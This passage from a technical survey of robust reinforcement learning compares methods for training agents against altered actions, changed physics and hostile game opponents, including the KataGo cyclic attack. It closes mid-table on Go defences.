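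The set is narrow because it contains only mixtures of effects that the available actions could already cause. The cart's commands run from no braking to full braking, so no mixture of them makes the cart speed up, but tilting the table would. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't handle every kind of worst case. However, the trainer has to choose only one number, and doesn't need a list of possible masses and frictions or a simulator that can change them.

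### Training with a learned attacker

For the probabilistic model, the training algorithm works like this:

1. Hold the attacker fixed and find the best policy against the mixture.
2. In each state, find the action with the lowest expected return under the current values.
3. Shift the attacker's probabilities a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards those actions.
4. Repeat until neither side changes.

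Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$, so the process converges if every calculation is exact. This guarantee does not extend to the noisy model, where the most harmful action in step 2 depends on the action the policy is about to take. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) later presented an algorithm for the probabilistic model that needs close to the minimum possible experience.

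For larger tasks, Tessler and colleagues adapted DDPG, which trains a deterministic policy for continuous actions. A second network acts as the attacker, and a shared critic estimates the value of the mixture. They used $\alpha=0.1$ for both models. For each attacker update, they updated the policy ten times in the probabilistic model and once in the noisy model. Updating the attacker more often than the policy, as is common elsewhere, made the results worse.

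Both versions beat ordinary DDPG on most of the simulated robots when the robot's mass changed or random actions replaced some of the policy's. They often did better even without these disturbances. The probabilistic version did worse than ordinary DDPG at balancing a pole, perhaps because the attacker was too strong for the policy to learn the task. These tests are weak evidence of security because none included an attacker trained against the finished policy.

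### Gradient attacks and adaptive strength

*Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training* (Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) uses a gradient attacker instead of a learned one. The task is Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has two engine controls, each ranging from −1 to 1. At every training step, the attacker moves the chosen action towards actions that have low probability under the policy, until the action stops changing. It then shrinks the change to fit a budget of 1. PPO learns from the result as usual.

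They trained seven agents for each of two ways of measuring the budget. A score between 2.5 and 3 means a landing with the engines off, and a score below 1 means a crash or a flight out of the frame. When the budget limited the sum of the two changes, the attack reduced ordinary agents' scores from 2.21 to 0.74, while adversarially trained agents scored 2.21 without an attack and 2.39 with one. When the budget limited the straight-line length of the change, the attacker could shift both controls by 0.71. Under this attack, ordinary agents scored 0.60 and adversarially trained agents scored 2.00, though the latter scored 1.74 without it.

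Both adversarially trained groups did better under attack than without it, which is odd. These agents had never flown without an attacker, so they may have learned to rely on its pushes. The attacker also planned only one step ahead. Wu and colleagues describe an attacker from the same research group that plans further ahead, but Tan and colleagues didn't test against it.

Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, found that a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.2 often reduced clean return, while 0.01 preserved it but gave less robustness to changes in mass. Their method, A2P-SAC, applies the noisy model to SAC, another standard algorithm, and adjusts the attacker's weight $\alpha$ during training, starting from 0.1. At each step, the algorithm measures the distance $d$ between the policy's action and the attacker's, and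 compares it with a running average. The published formula raises the weight when $d$ is below the average and lowers it when $d$ is above. The paper's explanation describes the reverse, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the code.

The researchers tested A2P-SAC on four simulated robots, each under 121 combinations of mass and friction. It did better overall than ordinary SAC and the noisy model with a fixed weight, most clearly on Hopper and Walker. On Hopper, the best setting had a return of 3,043 without an attack and 2,621 under an attack on observations.

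The adaptive rule may not have contributed much. One tested setting freezes the running average at its starting value of zero. Under the formula, the attacker's weight can then only fall, yet this run scored 2,972 and 2,566, almost as much as the best one. Distance is also a poor measure of harm, as the cart's early jolt of braking in the first section showed.

### Planning for the worst action without an attacker

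The strongest recent training method comes from Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*. The attacker in their model may add a change $\delta$ to the action, with no component larger than $\epsilon$. Instead of training this attacker, they learn a second Q-function that estimates the return under it:

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}Q_{\text{adv}}\bigl(s',\mu(s')+\delta\bigr)$$

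where $\mu(s')$ is the policy's next action. This is close to WocaR's worst-case value, but easier to set up. WocaR has to work out which actions a false observation could cause, whereas here the attacker can reach every action within $\epsilon$ of the chosen one.

Their main version, OA-TD3, builds on TD3, an improved form of DDPG:

1. Run the policy with ordinary exploration noise and no attacker, and store what happens.
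2. Update the ordinary Q-function and $Q_{\text{adv}}$. PGD with 15 to 20 steps finds the worst $\delta$.
3. Update the policy to raise a weighted sum of its ordinary value and its worst-case value, with a weight of 0.4 to 0.6 on the ordinary one.
4. If the gradients of the two values conflict, remove from each the part that opposes the other before adding them.

The last step matters. Without it, the return on the four-legged Ant under the strongest attack fell from 2,853 to 2,127.

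Each cell below gives the return without an attack, then the return under the strongest attack, which follows a worst-case Q-function trained separately for each finished policy. Actions range from −1 to 1, and the attack budget was 0.15 on Ant and 0.2 on the other robots.

| Training | Ant | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 5,548 / 719 | 3,953 / 740 | 3,155 / 621 | 9,745 / 2,941 |
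| TD3 with random action noise | 5,330 / 2,130 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,887 / 778 | 11,167 / 2,902 |
| Probabilistic or noisy model, whichever scored higher | 705 / 56 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 2,865 / 806 | 1,461 / 676 |
| OA-TD3 | 6,228 / 2,853 | 4,725 / 1,172 | 3,618 / 914 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

OA-TD3 has the best result in every column, but it loses between half and three quarters of its return under attack. Its lead over random noise on Walker2d and HalfCheetah is within the reported margins of error. The PPO version did much better on Hopper, with returns of 3,413 without an attack and 2,575 under attack, compared with 3,180 and 1,473 for ordinary PPO.

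The 2019 models perform very badly here. The older algorithm that Tessler and colleagues used may explain part of the gap, but the drop in clean return on Ant and HalfCheetah is too large to ignore.

OA-TD3's higher clean return is harder to explain. Tan and colleagues suggest that attacks during training help a policy explore, but OA-TD3 collects its data without an attacker. Planning for slightly wrong actions may favour more stable behaviour in general. Nie and colleagues also tuned two extra settings for each task, which may explain some of the gain.

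The method takes more computing time than TD3 (5.4 hours compared with 1.9 on Walker2d), mostly because of the PGD search. It also assumes a constant budget and continuous actions. The tests don't include an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, although such attackers have revealed weaknesses in several defences against false observations.

### Repairing commands in flight

Even a well-trained policy can't stop a command from being corrupted after it is sent. *ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) puts a small network called the monitor between a drone's policy and its motors. The attacker is software that overwrites one or more of four commands (pitch, roll, thrust and an overall speed setting called gain) while they are in memory.

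Training has two phases:

1. A "teacher" encoder receives the drone's state along with details of the attack, such as the size of the bias, and condenses them into 15 numbers. The policy learns to fly from this summary. The monitor learns to restore the original command from the summary, the command it received and a prediction of the drone's next state.
2. A "student" encoder learns to produce the same summary from the last 80 steps of flight, without the attack details. A student monitor learns to match the teacher's corrections.

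Only the policy and the two student networks run on the drone. The table shows the percentage of simulated missions completed. Plain RL has no encoder or monitor, and ARMOR is the drone defence from the previous section.

| Command attacked | Plain RL | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 18 | 25 | 95 |
| Roll | 19 | 23 | 94 |
| Thrust | 61 | 68 | 97 |
| Gain | 64 | 85 | 94 |
| All four | 0 | 0 | 67 |

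ASGARD had no crashes when the attacker changed a single command, but crashed in 10 per cent of missions when the attacker changed all four. When a roll bias grew gradually, ASGARD completed every mission and ARMOR completed none. Protection against unfamiliar attacks was uneven. After training only on gain attacks, ASGARD completed 96 per cent of missions under thrust attacks but 44 per cent under pitch attacks.

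The comparison omits two obvious baselines. The first is a policy trained to be robust to altered actions, such as OA-PPO. ARMOR was designed for false sensor readings instead. The second is a copy of the policy in place of the monitor. The monitor receives the same summary as the policy, so it could learn to recompute the command and ignore the one it received. A copy of the policy would do this without extra training.

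The monitor's position also matters, because an attacker who can overwrite its output on the way to the motors bypasses the monitor completely. Salehi and Pattabiraman say only that the monitor shortens the window for tampering.

### Faulty execution and a changed world

Training against altered actions prepares a policy for commands that go wrong in an otherwise unchanged environment. Some physical changes, such as the cart's slippery floor, have the same effect as a bad command, so these methods can also help with changed mass or friction. But the training doesn't include new obstacles, or slopes with effects the policy's own actions couldn't reproduce. It also doesn't prepare the policy for false readings, because the policy observes the true result of every altered action.

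Training against one kind of action attack can give less protection against others. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* trains policies on recorded data and then alters their actions during fine-tuning. The policies were most robust when the test used the same kind of disturbance as the fine-tuning. Some researchers therefore combine attack surfaces. *Keep on Going* (2025) trains humanoid robots against an attacker that changes both observations and actions, only when the robot is most vulnerable. GRAD and ASA-PPO also cover several surfaces. Some robot models that follow written instructions are trained with action noise.

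Tan and colleagues and Nie and colleagues both note that altered actions have been studied much less than false observations. The evidence is also less mature. For observations, tests with ATLA's attacker and then PA-AD showed that earlier defences were weaker than they had seemed, and later researchers had to test against both. Action defences have no comparable series of shared, increasingly strong attackers, so their scores are hard to compare across papers. Hardware evidence is scarce for both kinds of attack. All the results reported here for altered actions come from simulators, and Salehi and Pattabiraman leave tests on real drones to future work. The main results for false observations in the previous two sections also come from simulated robots, games and grid worlds.

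## Training against altered environments

An environment attack changes the world the policy acts in, for example by greasing the floor or pushing a robot's body. The policy's readings are accurate and its commands reach the motors intact, but it has to learn to do its task in a world that behaves differently. Other players in a game also change the world, but they have goals of their own, so the next section covers them.

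### Three floors and two policies

Suppose a robot may have to work on any of three floors, and training has produced two candidate policies. A policy's regret on a floor is the best return any available policy gets there minus the policy's own return.

| Policy | Floor 1 | Floor 2 | Floor 3 | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 5 | 65 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 10 | 43.3 | 10 | 40 |

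Policy A has the higher average and the lower maximum regret. Policy B has the better worst case, but only because of the third floor, where both policies nearly fail. B scores 40 points lower than A on the first floor, 30 lower on the second and 5 higher on the third. If the first two floors are equally likely, B has the higher expected return only when the robot is on the third floor more than 87.5 per cent of the time. If the third floor is left out of the set, A has the better worst case, by 90 to 60.

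The methods in this section differ mainly in which of these columns they are meant to improve. The simplest is domain randomisation, which has no attacker. It draws the physical settings at random for each run and trains an ordinary policy to maximise average return across those settings.

### The robust Markov decision process

The worst-case column corresponds to the robust Markov decision process, which replaces the single transition function $T$ with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible transition functions, called the uncertainty set. The goal is to find the policy with the highest return under the transition function in $\mathcal{P}$ that harms it most.

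The standard way to solve it is a worst-case version of the Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{T\in\mathcal{P}}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

Computing the right-hand side once for every state is called a backup. Suppose braking leads either to a safe stop worth 10 or to a fall worth 0, and the probability of a fall is between 0.1 and 0.3. Without discounting, the backup uses the worst case, 0.3, and values braking at 7. If turning away is worth 8 for certain, the policy turns away, although braking would be worth 9 if the probability of a fall were 0.1. Repeated backups converge for the same reason as in the state-adversarial model.

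The backup finds the worst transitions for each state separately, so it works only if the attacker can choose them separately. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls a set of possible transitions s-rectangular if the attacker's choice in one state does not limit its choice in any other. With such a set, finding the worst case for a fixed policy amounts to solving an ordinary decision process, in which the attacker's action in each state is its choice of transition probabilities.

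A stronger version, sa-rectangularity, lets the attacker choose separately for each action as well. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates the difference with a shop that orders stock. An s-rectangular attacker can set customer demand based only on the stock on the shelves. An sa-rectangular attacker can also respond to today's order, making demand low after a large order and high after a small one.

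### What rectangularity costs

Real physical quantities are rarely independent from state to state. Suppose a delivery robot crosses a flat stretch and then a ramp in a building with one kind of floor throughout. Its rewards on the flat and the ramp are 10 and 2 if the floor is slick, and 4 and 8 if it is rough, so the total is 12 either way. A rectangular attacker, which chooses the floor separately in each state, can make the flat rough and the ramp slick, reducing the total to 6. If a detour guarantees a reward of 9, the policy takes it and gives up 3 points to avoid a combination of floors that can't occur.

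Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, make the same objection with a pendulum whose mass and rod length are uncertain. Under rectangularity, the attacker can give it a new mass and length at every step. The resulting policy can be extremely cautious. In a grid world from *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, worst-case backups produce a policy that avoids the path to the goal.

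Giving up rectangularity makes the problem much harder. Grand-Clément shows that even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. The proof uses a task in which the policy earns a reward only at its starting state, so the attacker tries to keep it away from that state for as long as possible. The longest delay comes from a tour that visits every other state exactly once, and deciding whether such a tour exists is known to be NP-hard.

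The best policy may also need a memory. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a rewarding state and the other to a worthless one, and the attacker decides which is which at the start of the run. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy without memory flips a coin every time and earns about 24.9. A policy that flips a coin once and remembers where the chosen action led earns about 49.3. If the attacker could swap the actions at every visit, remembering would be useless, so training against such an attacker does not reward a policy for learning which environment it is in.

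*Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) still lists rectangularity among the main conditions for an efficient solution, and notes that narrower, less conservative uncertainty sets require methods that don't assume it. The deep methods below mostly give up the guarantees and search for a harmful environment by trial and error.

### RARL: an attacker that pushes

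*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced RARL, which avoids listing everything that might differ between a simulator and the real world by modeling the differences as forces. Extra friction, for instance, acts like a push against the direction of motion. A second policy applies these forces to chosen points on the robot's body, such as the foot of the one-legged Hopper or both feet of Walker2d.

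The policy and the attacker co-train from random weights. Each learns in turn while the other is frozen, for 500 rounds on most tasks. The attacker's budget is the maximum force it can apply, and Pinto and colleagues warn that setting it very high makes learning unstable.

"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" compares 50 RARL policies per task with policies trained by TRPO, a predecessor of PPO. On four of the five simulated tasks, RARL had a higher average return even when nothing disturbed the robot. The fifth task was too easy to show a difference between the methods. The paper also reports that RARL's policies performed better than TRPO's when masses and frictions were changed.

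Later tests were less favourable. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) explains why alternating between the two players can fail badly. Suppose the policy controls a single number $x$, the attacker controls $y$, and the return is $y^2-x^2+3xy$. The policy's best response is $x=1.5y$ and the attacker's is $y=-1.5x$. If $y$ starts at 1, the policy moves to 1.5, the attacker to −2.25 and the policy to −3.375. The players keep moving away from the solution, $x=y=0$, without limit, rather than circling as they did in matching pennies.

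Small simultaneous gradient steps solve this problem. With a step size of 0.1, the players' distance from the solution shrinks by about 15 per cent per step. RARL doesn't compute a full best response in each round, so it need not diverge as quickly as a method that does, but it still could.

### EPOpt: training on the worst runs

EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced in 2016, has no second policy to train. It looks for hard conditions by sampling many and keeping the worst:

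1. Draw a batch of simulator settings, such as masses and frictions, from a probability distribution.
2. Run the policy in each and rank the runs by return.
3. Keep only the lowest-scoring share, such as the worst tenth, and update the policy on those runs.
4. If runs from the real robot are available, shift the distribution towards settings that would explain them.

The quantity it improves is the conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst share of runs:

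$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{c}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,G \mid G\le q_{c}\,\bigr]$$

where $G$ is the return of a run and $q_c$ is the value below which a share $c$ of the returns fall. With $c=1$ this is the average that domain randomisation maximises, and as $c$ shrinks it approaches the worst case. On the three floors, training on the worst third favours policy B by 10 to 5, while training on the worst two thirds favours A by 47.5 to 35.

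Only the chosen share of each batch trains the policy, so a small $c$ wastes most of the simulation. A few hopeless settings can also fill the worst tenth, leaving the policy to practise tasks it can't do. Step 4 can reduce this problem by lowering the probability of settings that differ from the real robot's.

### M2TD3: searching for the worst physics

Tanabe and colleagues' own method, M2TD3, searches directly for the masses and frictions that most harm the policy's performance. It assumes that these parameters, written $\omega$, stay fixed during a run but may differ between runs, as they would among mass-produced robots with small manufacturing differences.

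M2TD3 extends TD3, the algorithm behind OA-TD3 in the previous section, with a Q-function $Q(s,a,\omega)$ that takes the physical parameters as an extra input. This lets it predict how the policy would do in a world that it isn't currently running in. The method keeps several candidates for the worst $\omega$, five by default:

1. Choose the physics for the next run. Early in training, draw $\omega$ uniformly from the whole permitted range. Later, draw it from near the candidates, in proportion to how often each has been the worst.
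2. Run the policy and store each step together with $\omega$.
3. Update the Q-function on stored steps.
4. Find the candidate with the lowest predicted return. In one simultaneous update, change the policy to raise that return and the candidate to lower it.
5. Replace a candidate with a random one if it is nearly a copy of another or is hardly ever the worst.

Several candidates are needed because a single one can get stuck at one setting, which leaves the policy robust near that setting but weak elsewhere. When the task was to balance a pole of unknown mass, the worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten. Replacing candidates that were seldom the worst also helped, as the five-candidate version scored 541 without this step. Replacing near-copies made no such difference.

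The same study gives the best evidence on whether giving an attacker too much freedom in deep reinforcement learning makes policies overly cautious, as rectangularity does in theory. It compares M2-DDPG, a version of M2TD3 built on the older DDPG algorithm, with M3DDPG, which also uses DDPG but assumes the worst parameters anew at every step. M2-DDPG had the higher worst-case return on 17 of 19 tasks. On HalfCheetah with two parameters varying, it scored 2,540 and M3DDPG scored −580. The tests held the physics fixed during each run, so M3DDPG had prepared for step-by-step changes that did not occur.

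### RRLS: attackers against randomisation

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests these methods on the same simulated robots. Its main comparison varies three physical parameters per robot and trains every method for 5 million steps with ten random seeds. It then tests the trained policies, without an attacker, on a grid of parameter values that covers the whole range.

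Each cell below gives the worst-case return and then the average return over the grid. "Noisy actions" is Tessler and colleagues' noisy model from the previous section.

| Robot | What varies (normal value) | TD3 | Noisy actions | RARL | Domain randomisation | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Torso mass 0.1–3 (0.33), two front-leg masses 0.01–3 (0.04 and 0.06) | −124 / 2,600 | −745 / 4,198 | 960 / 4,651 | 20 / 7,501 | 2,323 / 5,577 |
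| HalfCheetah | Friction 0.1–4 (0.4), torso mass 0.1–7 (6.36), back-thigh mass 0.1–3 (1.53) | −546 / 2,351 | −819 / 1,389 | −212 / 207 | 2,211 / 6,170 | 2,032 / 4,001 |
| Hopper | Friction 0.1–3 (1), torso mass 0.1–3 (3.53), thigh mass 0.1–4 (3.93) | 69 / 733 | 6 / 340 | 170 / 276 | 245 / 1,688 | 274 / 1,193 |
| Humanoid standing up | Torso mass 0.1–16 (8.32), foot mass 0.1–5 (1.77), thigh mass 0.1–8 (4.53) | 64,577 / 100,533 | 48,318 / 92,972 | 67,822 / 104,765 | 64,887 / 110,940 | 71,901 / 109,598 |
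| Walker | Friction 0.1–4 (0.7), torso mass 0.1–5 (3.53), thigh mass 0.1–6 (3.93) | 114 / 2,965 | 16 / 1,501 | 360 / 2,493 | 1,318 / 4,611 | 2,214 / 4,311 |

Domain randomisation has the best average performance on all five robots. M2TD3 has the best worst-case performance on four, but its lead over randomisation is clearly larger than the variation between training runs only on Ant. On HalfCheetah, randomisation is slightly ahead even in the worst case. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that this robot is naturally well balanced whatever its mass or friction, so a cautious policy has little advantage.

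Hopper is a real case of the three-floors example. No method's worst-case return exceeds 274, so some settings are close to hopeless for every policy tested. M2TD3's average return is 495 points lower than randomisation's, while its worst-case return is 29 points higher, a difference well within the noise.

RARL has better worst-case performance than randomisation on Ant and the humanoid, but worse on the other three robots. Its average performance is also below plain TD3's on three robots, so it is a poor choice for a robot that will mostly operate in normal conditions. The noisy-action model has lower worst-case performance than TD3 on all five. Training against altered actions can help with changed physics, as discussed in the previous section, but here it was no substitute for varying the physics.

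In the tests, a front leg on Ant can weigh 75 times its normal value, and Hopper's normal torso mass of 3.53 is outside the test range. TD3 trains only at the normal values, so it never trains on any of the Hopper versions used in the test. A method's lead over TD3 on Hopper is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle the small errors in a well-measured simulator.

Tanabe and colleagues' earlier experiments support the same conclusion. M2TD3 had better worst-case performance on 13 of their 19 tasks and randomisation on the other 6, while randomisation had better average performance on 13. Randomisation's clearest worst-case win, 6,760 to 5,270, was on a HalfCheetah task that appears to vary the physics over a narrower range. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that optimising a worst case is generally less stable than optimising an average. RARL did very badly, but they tested a modified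 version whose attacker set masses and frictions instead of applying forces.

The ranking is not yet settled. Schott and colleagues describe RRLS as young and not yet widely adopted. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, an earlier study with a different benchmark, found that algorithms not designed for robustness did about as well as those that were.

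### Physics that drifts slowly

Between fixed physics and an attacker that can change everything at each step lies slow change, such as a part wearing out or traffic building up. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* models it by letting the attacker move the physical parameters $\psi$ by at most $L$ per step:

$$\psi_t=\psi_{t-1}+b_t,\qquad \lVert b_t\rVert\le L$$

The attacker's action is now the small change $b_t$, and the state of the problem includes the present parameters. The worst-case backup becomes

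$$V(s,\psi)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lVert b\rVert\le L}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[R+\gamma V(s',\psi+b)\bigr]$$

It converges if the policy observes $\psi$. A real robot usually can't measure its own friction, so Zouitine and colleagues also train policies that observe only the ordinary state, and others that also observe the previous state and action. Neither version is guaranteed to converge.

The change to an existing method is small. At each step, the attacker picks new parameters within a distance $L$ of the old ones, the simulator runs with them, and both players update as before. The experiments scaled each parameter to run from 0 to 1 and used $L=0.001$, so moving one parameter across its whole range takes at least 1,000 steps, the length of a full run.

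The table uses the robots and parameter ranges of the RRLS comparison. Its scores are scaled so that TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1 on each robot, then averaged over the five robots. In the slow-drift test, each finished policy faced an attacker trained from scratch against it for 5 million steps.

| Training | Worst case, slow drift | Worst case, fixed physics | Average, fixed physics |
|---|---|---|---|
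| TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL with slow drift | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.53 |
| M2TD3 with slow drift | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |

Limiting the attacker's speed improved both methods in every column. Randomisation never trains against an attacker, but it did better than ordinary M2TD3 against one that drifts slowly. The drift-trained policies also did better than the older methods when the parameters moved at random up to 100 times as fast, so they weren't adapted to only one speed.

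Under slow drift, M2TD3 scored 1.39 even when its policy could see the true physics parameters, while the drift-trained version in the table scored 2.90 without seeing them, so knowing the parameters is not enough to explain the gain. Zouitine and colleagues attribute the lower score to excess caution in the older training.

However, the averages don't show that drift-trained M2TD3 failed on Ant with fixed physics. Its worst-case score there was −0.06, on a scale where TD3 scores 0 and ordinary M2TD3 scores 1. This scale also exaggerates differences on robots where M2TD3 and TD3 score similarly. These results come from the same group as RRLS and reuse its baseline scores, so they aren't an independent check on it.

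### PAIRED: an attacker that maximises regret

An attacker that only lowers the return has an easy way to win, which is to build a world where nobody can succeed. PAIRED, which Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes this incentive by training a third model, an "antagonist" that attempts the same task as the policy:

1. The attacker builds an environment, for example by placing the walls of a maze.
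2. The policy and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's return minus the policy's.
4. The policy updates to reduce the regret, while the attacker and the antagonist update to increase it.

The policy and the antagonist both earn no reward in a maze with no way out, so the regret is zero and the attacker gains nothing by building it. The attacker does best with environments that the antagonist can solve but the policy can't yet. These environments have to become harder as the policy improves, so the policy gets a curriculum without anyone designing one.

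In the three-floor example, if the antagonist always gets the best return in the table, an attacker facing policy B chooses the first floor, where the regret is 40. Against policy A, the highest regret it can find is 5. Training therefore moves the policy from B towards A, whereas a worst-case attacker would move it from A towards B. Tanabe and colleagues describe such methods as a way to generalise over the whole set without being too cautious.

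The regret estimate depends on how well the antagonist performs. If the policy and the antagonist both fail on a floor that a better policy could cross, the measured regret is zero and the attacker has no reason to choose that floor. A policy with low regret can also be unsafe. Policy A has the smallest regret available but still gets only 5 on the third floor, which matters if an enemy can choose where the robot works.

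### Evidence from physical robots

Domain randomisation has the stronger record outside simulation. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a survey, describes a 2017 experiment in which Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector entirely on artificial images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, which was accurate enough for a robot to grasp them. OpenAI's robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube in 2019 used automatic domain randomisation, which widens the ranges of the randomised settings as the policy improves. Like the schedules in the section on training loops, this method matches difficulty to the policy's ability, but it doesn't use an attacker.

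*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested randomisation on newer robot models that follow written instructions. Policies trained on unvaried simulations did poorly on the real robot. Varying the camera position and table height helped more than varying the background, the lighting or the clutter on the table, and varying all five worked best. Changing the scene in every frame also worked better than changing it once per run. In the wind example of Vinitsky and colleagues, by contrast, gusts that changed at every step cancelled out. The results probably differ because a new camera angle has no physical effect that the next frame could undo.

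These experiments show that policies trained with randomisation transfer to hardware, but none included an attacker for comparison, so they do not show whether training against one would have worked better. The last experiment varied what the robot saw and where objects were placed, but not masses or friction. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), another survey, lists adversarial training as a remedy for mismatches in actuation, perception and dynamics, and randomisation as a remedy for mismatches of every kind.

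### When to add an attacker

Randomisation is the better starting point when conditions vary by chance and the goal is a high average return. It can also match adversarial training on worst-case performance if the robot is naturally stable, the range of physics is narrow, or no policy can succeed in the hardest settings.

Randomisation gives a policy little training on rare combinations of parameters. Suppose a policy fails only when three parameters are all in the lowest tenth of their ranges. Uniform sampling produces that combination about once in 1,000 runs. Training for 5 million steps gives 5,000 full-length runs, so the policy trains on it about five times. The resulting policy can score well on average and still have a very poor worst case. On Ant, randomisation had by far the best average, 7,501, but its worst case was 20. On the pole-balancing task, it failed in the same way with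 light poles. Its average of 932 was close to M2TD3's 966, but its worst case was 318, compared with 822 for M2TD3.

Someone training a policy can find out which situation they are in before building an attacker. If the environment has three parameters with ten values each, they can test a randomised policy in all 1,000 settings, which takes little compute compared with training. They can then train a specialist policy in each of the few worst settings. If the specialists fail too, those settings are like the third floor, and training against a worst-case attacker would mostly make the policy more cautious. If the specialists succeed, the randomised policy is missing something it could learn, and an attacker that puts it in those settings more often is worth building.

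## Training against hostile opponents

An opponent in a game is also part of the policy's environment, but it can change that environment only by making legal moves. It can't falsify the policy's observations, weaken its actions or alter the physics. However, no distance budget limits how far the opponent's moves may stray from normal play.

As with false observations, finding the best attack on a frozen policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. If the policy chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ and the attacker makes move $b$, the attacker faces the transition function

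$$T_{\text{att}}(s'\mid s,b)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

The attacker doesn't have to play well in general. It only has to find moves that this particular policy answers badly.

### Robots that win lying down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, showed this with simulated humanoid robots. In one contest, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had trained for at least 680 million steps by self-play, here against earlier versions of its opponent. The researchers then trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. The new blocker won 86 per cent of its runs, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, never standing up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

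When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 per cent of games against the same blocker. The blocker's posture therefore worked like an observation attack, even though everything the runner observed was accurate.

Retraining the runner against this attacker cut the attacker's win rate to about 10 per cent. A new attacker trained against the retrained runner then won at least as often as the original had. But the new attacker had to trip the runner physically, which Gleave and colleagues took as a sign that repeated retraining might protect against a range of attackers. Later work on the board game Go tested that idea on a much stronger policy.

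### The weakness in KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses the network to look ahead. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move. The December 2023 version needs about 64 visits to play better than any human.

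Go ought to be an easy game to defend. The attacker has few legal moves, and there is no basic conflict between clean and attacked return, because a perfect player would do well against everyone. Even so, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers that beat KataGo:

1. Freeze KataGo and start the attacker from random weights.
2. Let them play. The attacker also uses a tree search, and it queries KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It needs the network's outputs but not its weights.
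3. Train the attacker only on its own moves, so that it learns to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. Once the attacker wins often enough, switch to a later version of KataGo or give KataGo more search.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Training it took just 20 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor), but the attack worked only when KataGo used little or no search. A hard-coded rule against early passing stopped the attack.

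Repeating the attack against the patched program took 2,223 GPU-days and exposed a much deeper flaw. The attacker sets up a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, as an amateur would, but it usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until just before the ring is captured.

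This "cyclic" attack won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games at 10 million visits, a setting that takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. The attacker nevertheless loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games.

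### Three defences and their results

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of removing the weakness: training on constructed positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Win rates below are percentages. An attacker's compute includes the training of any attacker it started from, and is given as a percentage of the compute used to train the program it attacks. A copy of the program would win half its games with 100% of the compute, so an attack is interesting when it wins more often with much less.

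| Program | Earlier attackers' win rate | New attacker | New attacker's win rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | – | Original cyclic | 97 at 4,096 visits, 72 at 10 million | 10 |
| Constructed positions, December 2023 | 0 | Cyclic | 65 at 4,096, 27 at 65,536 | 13 |
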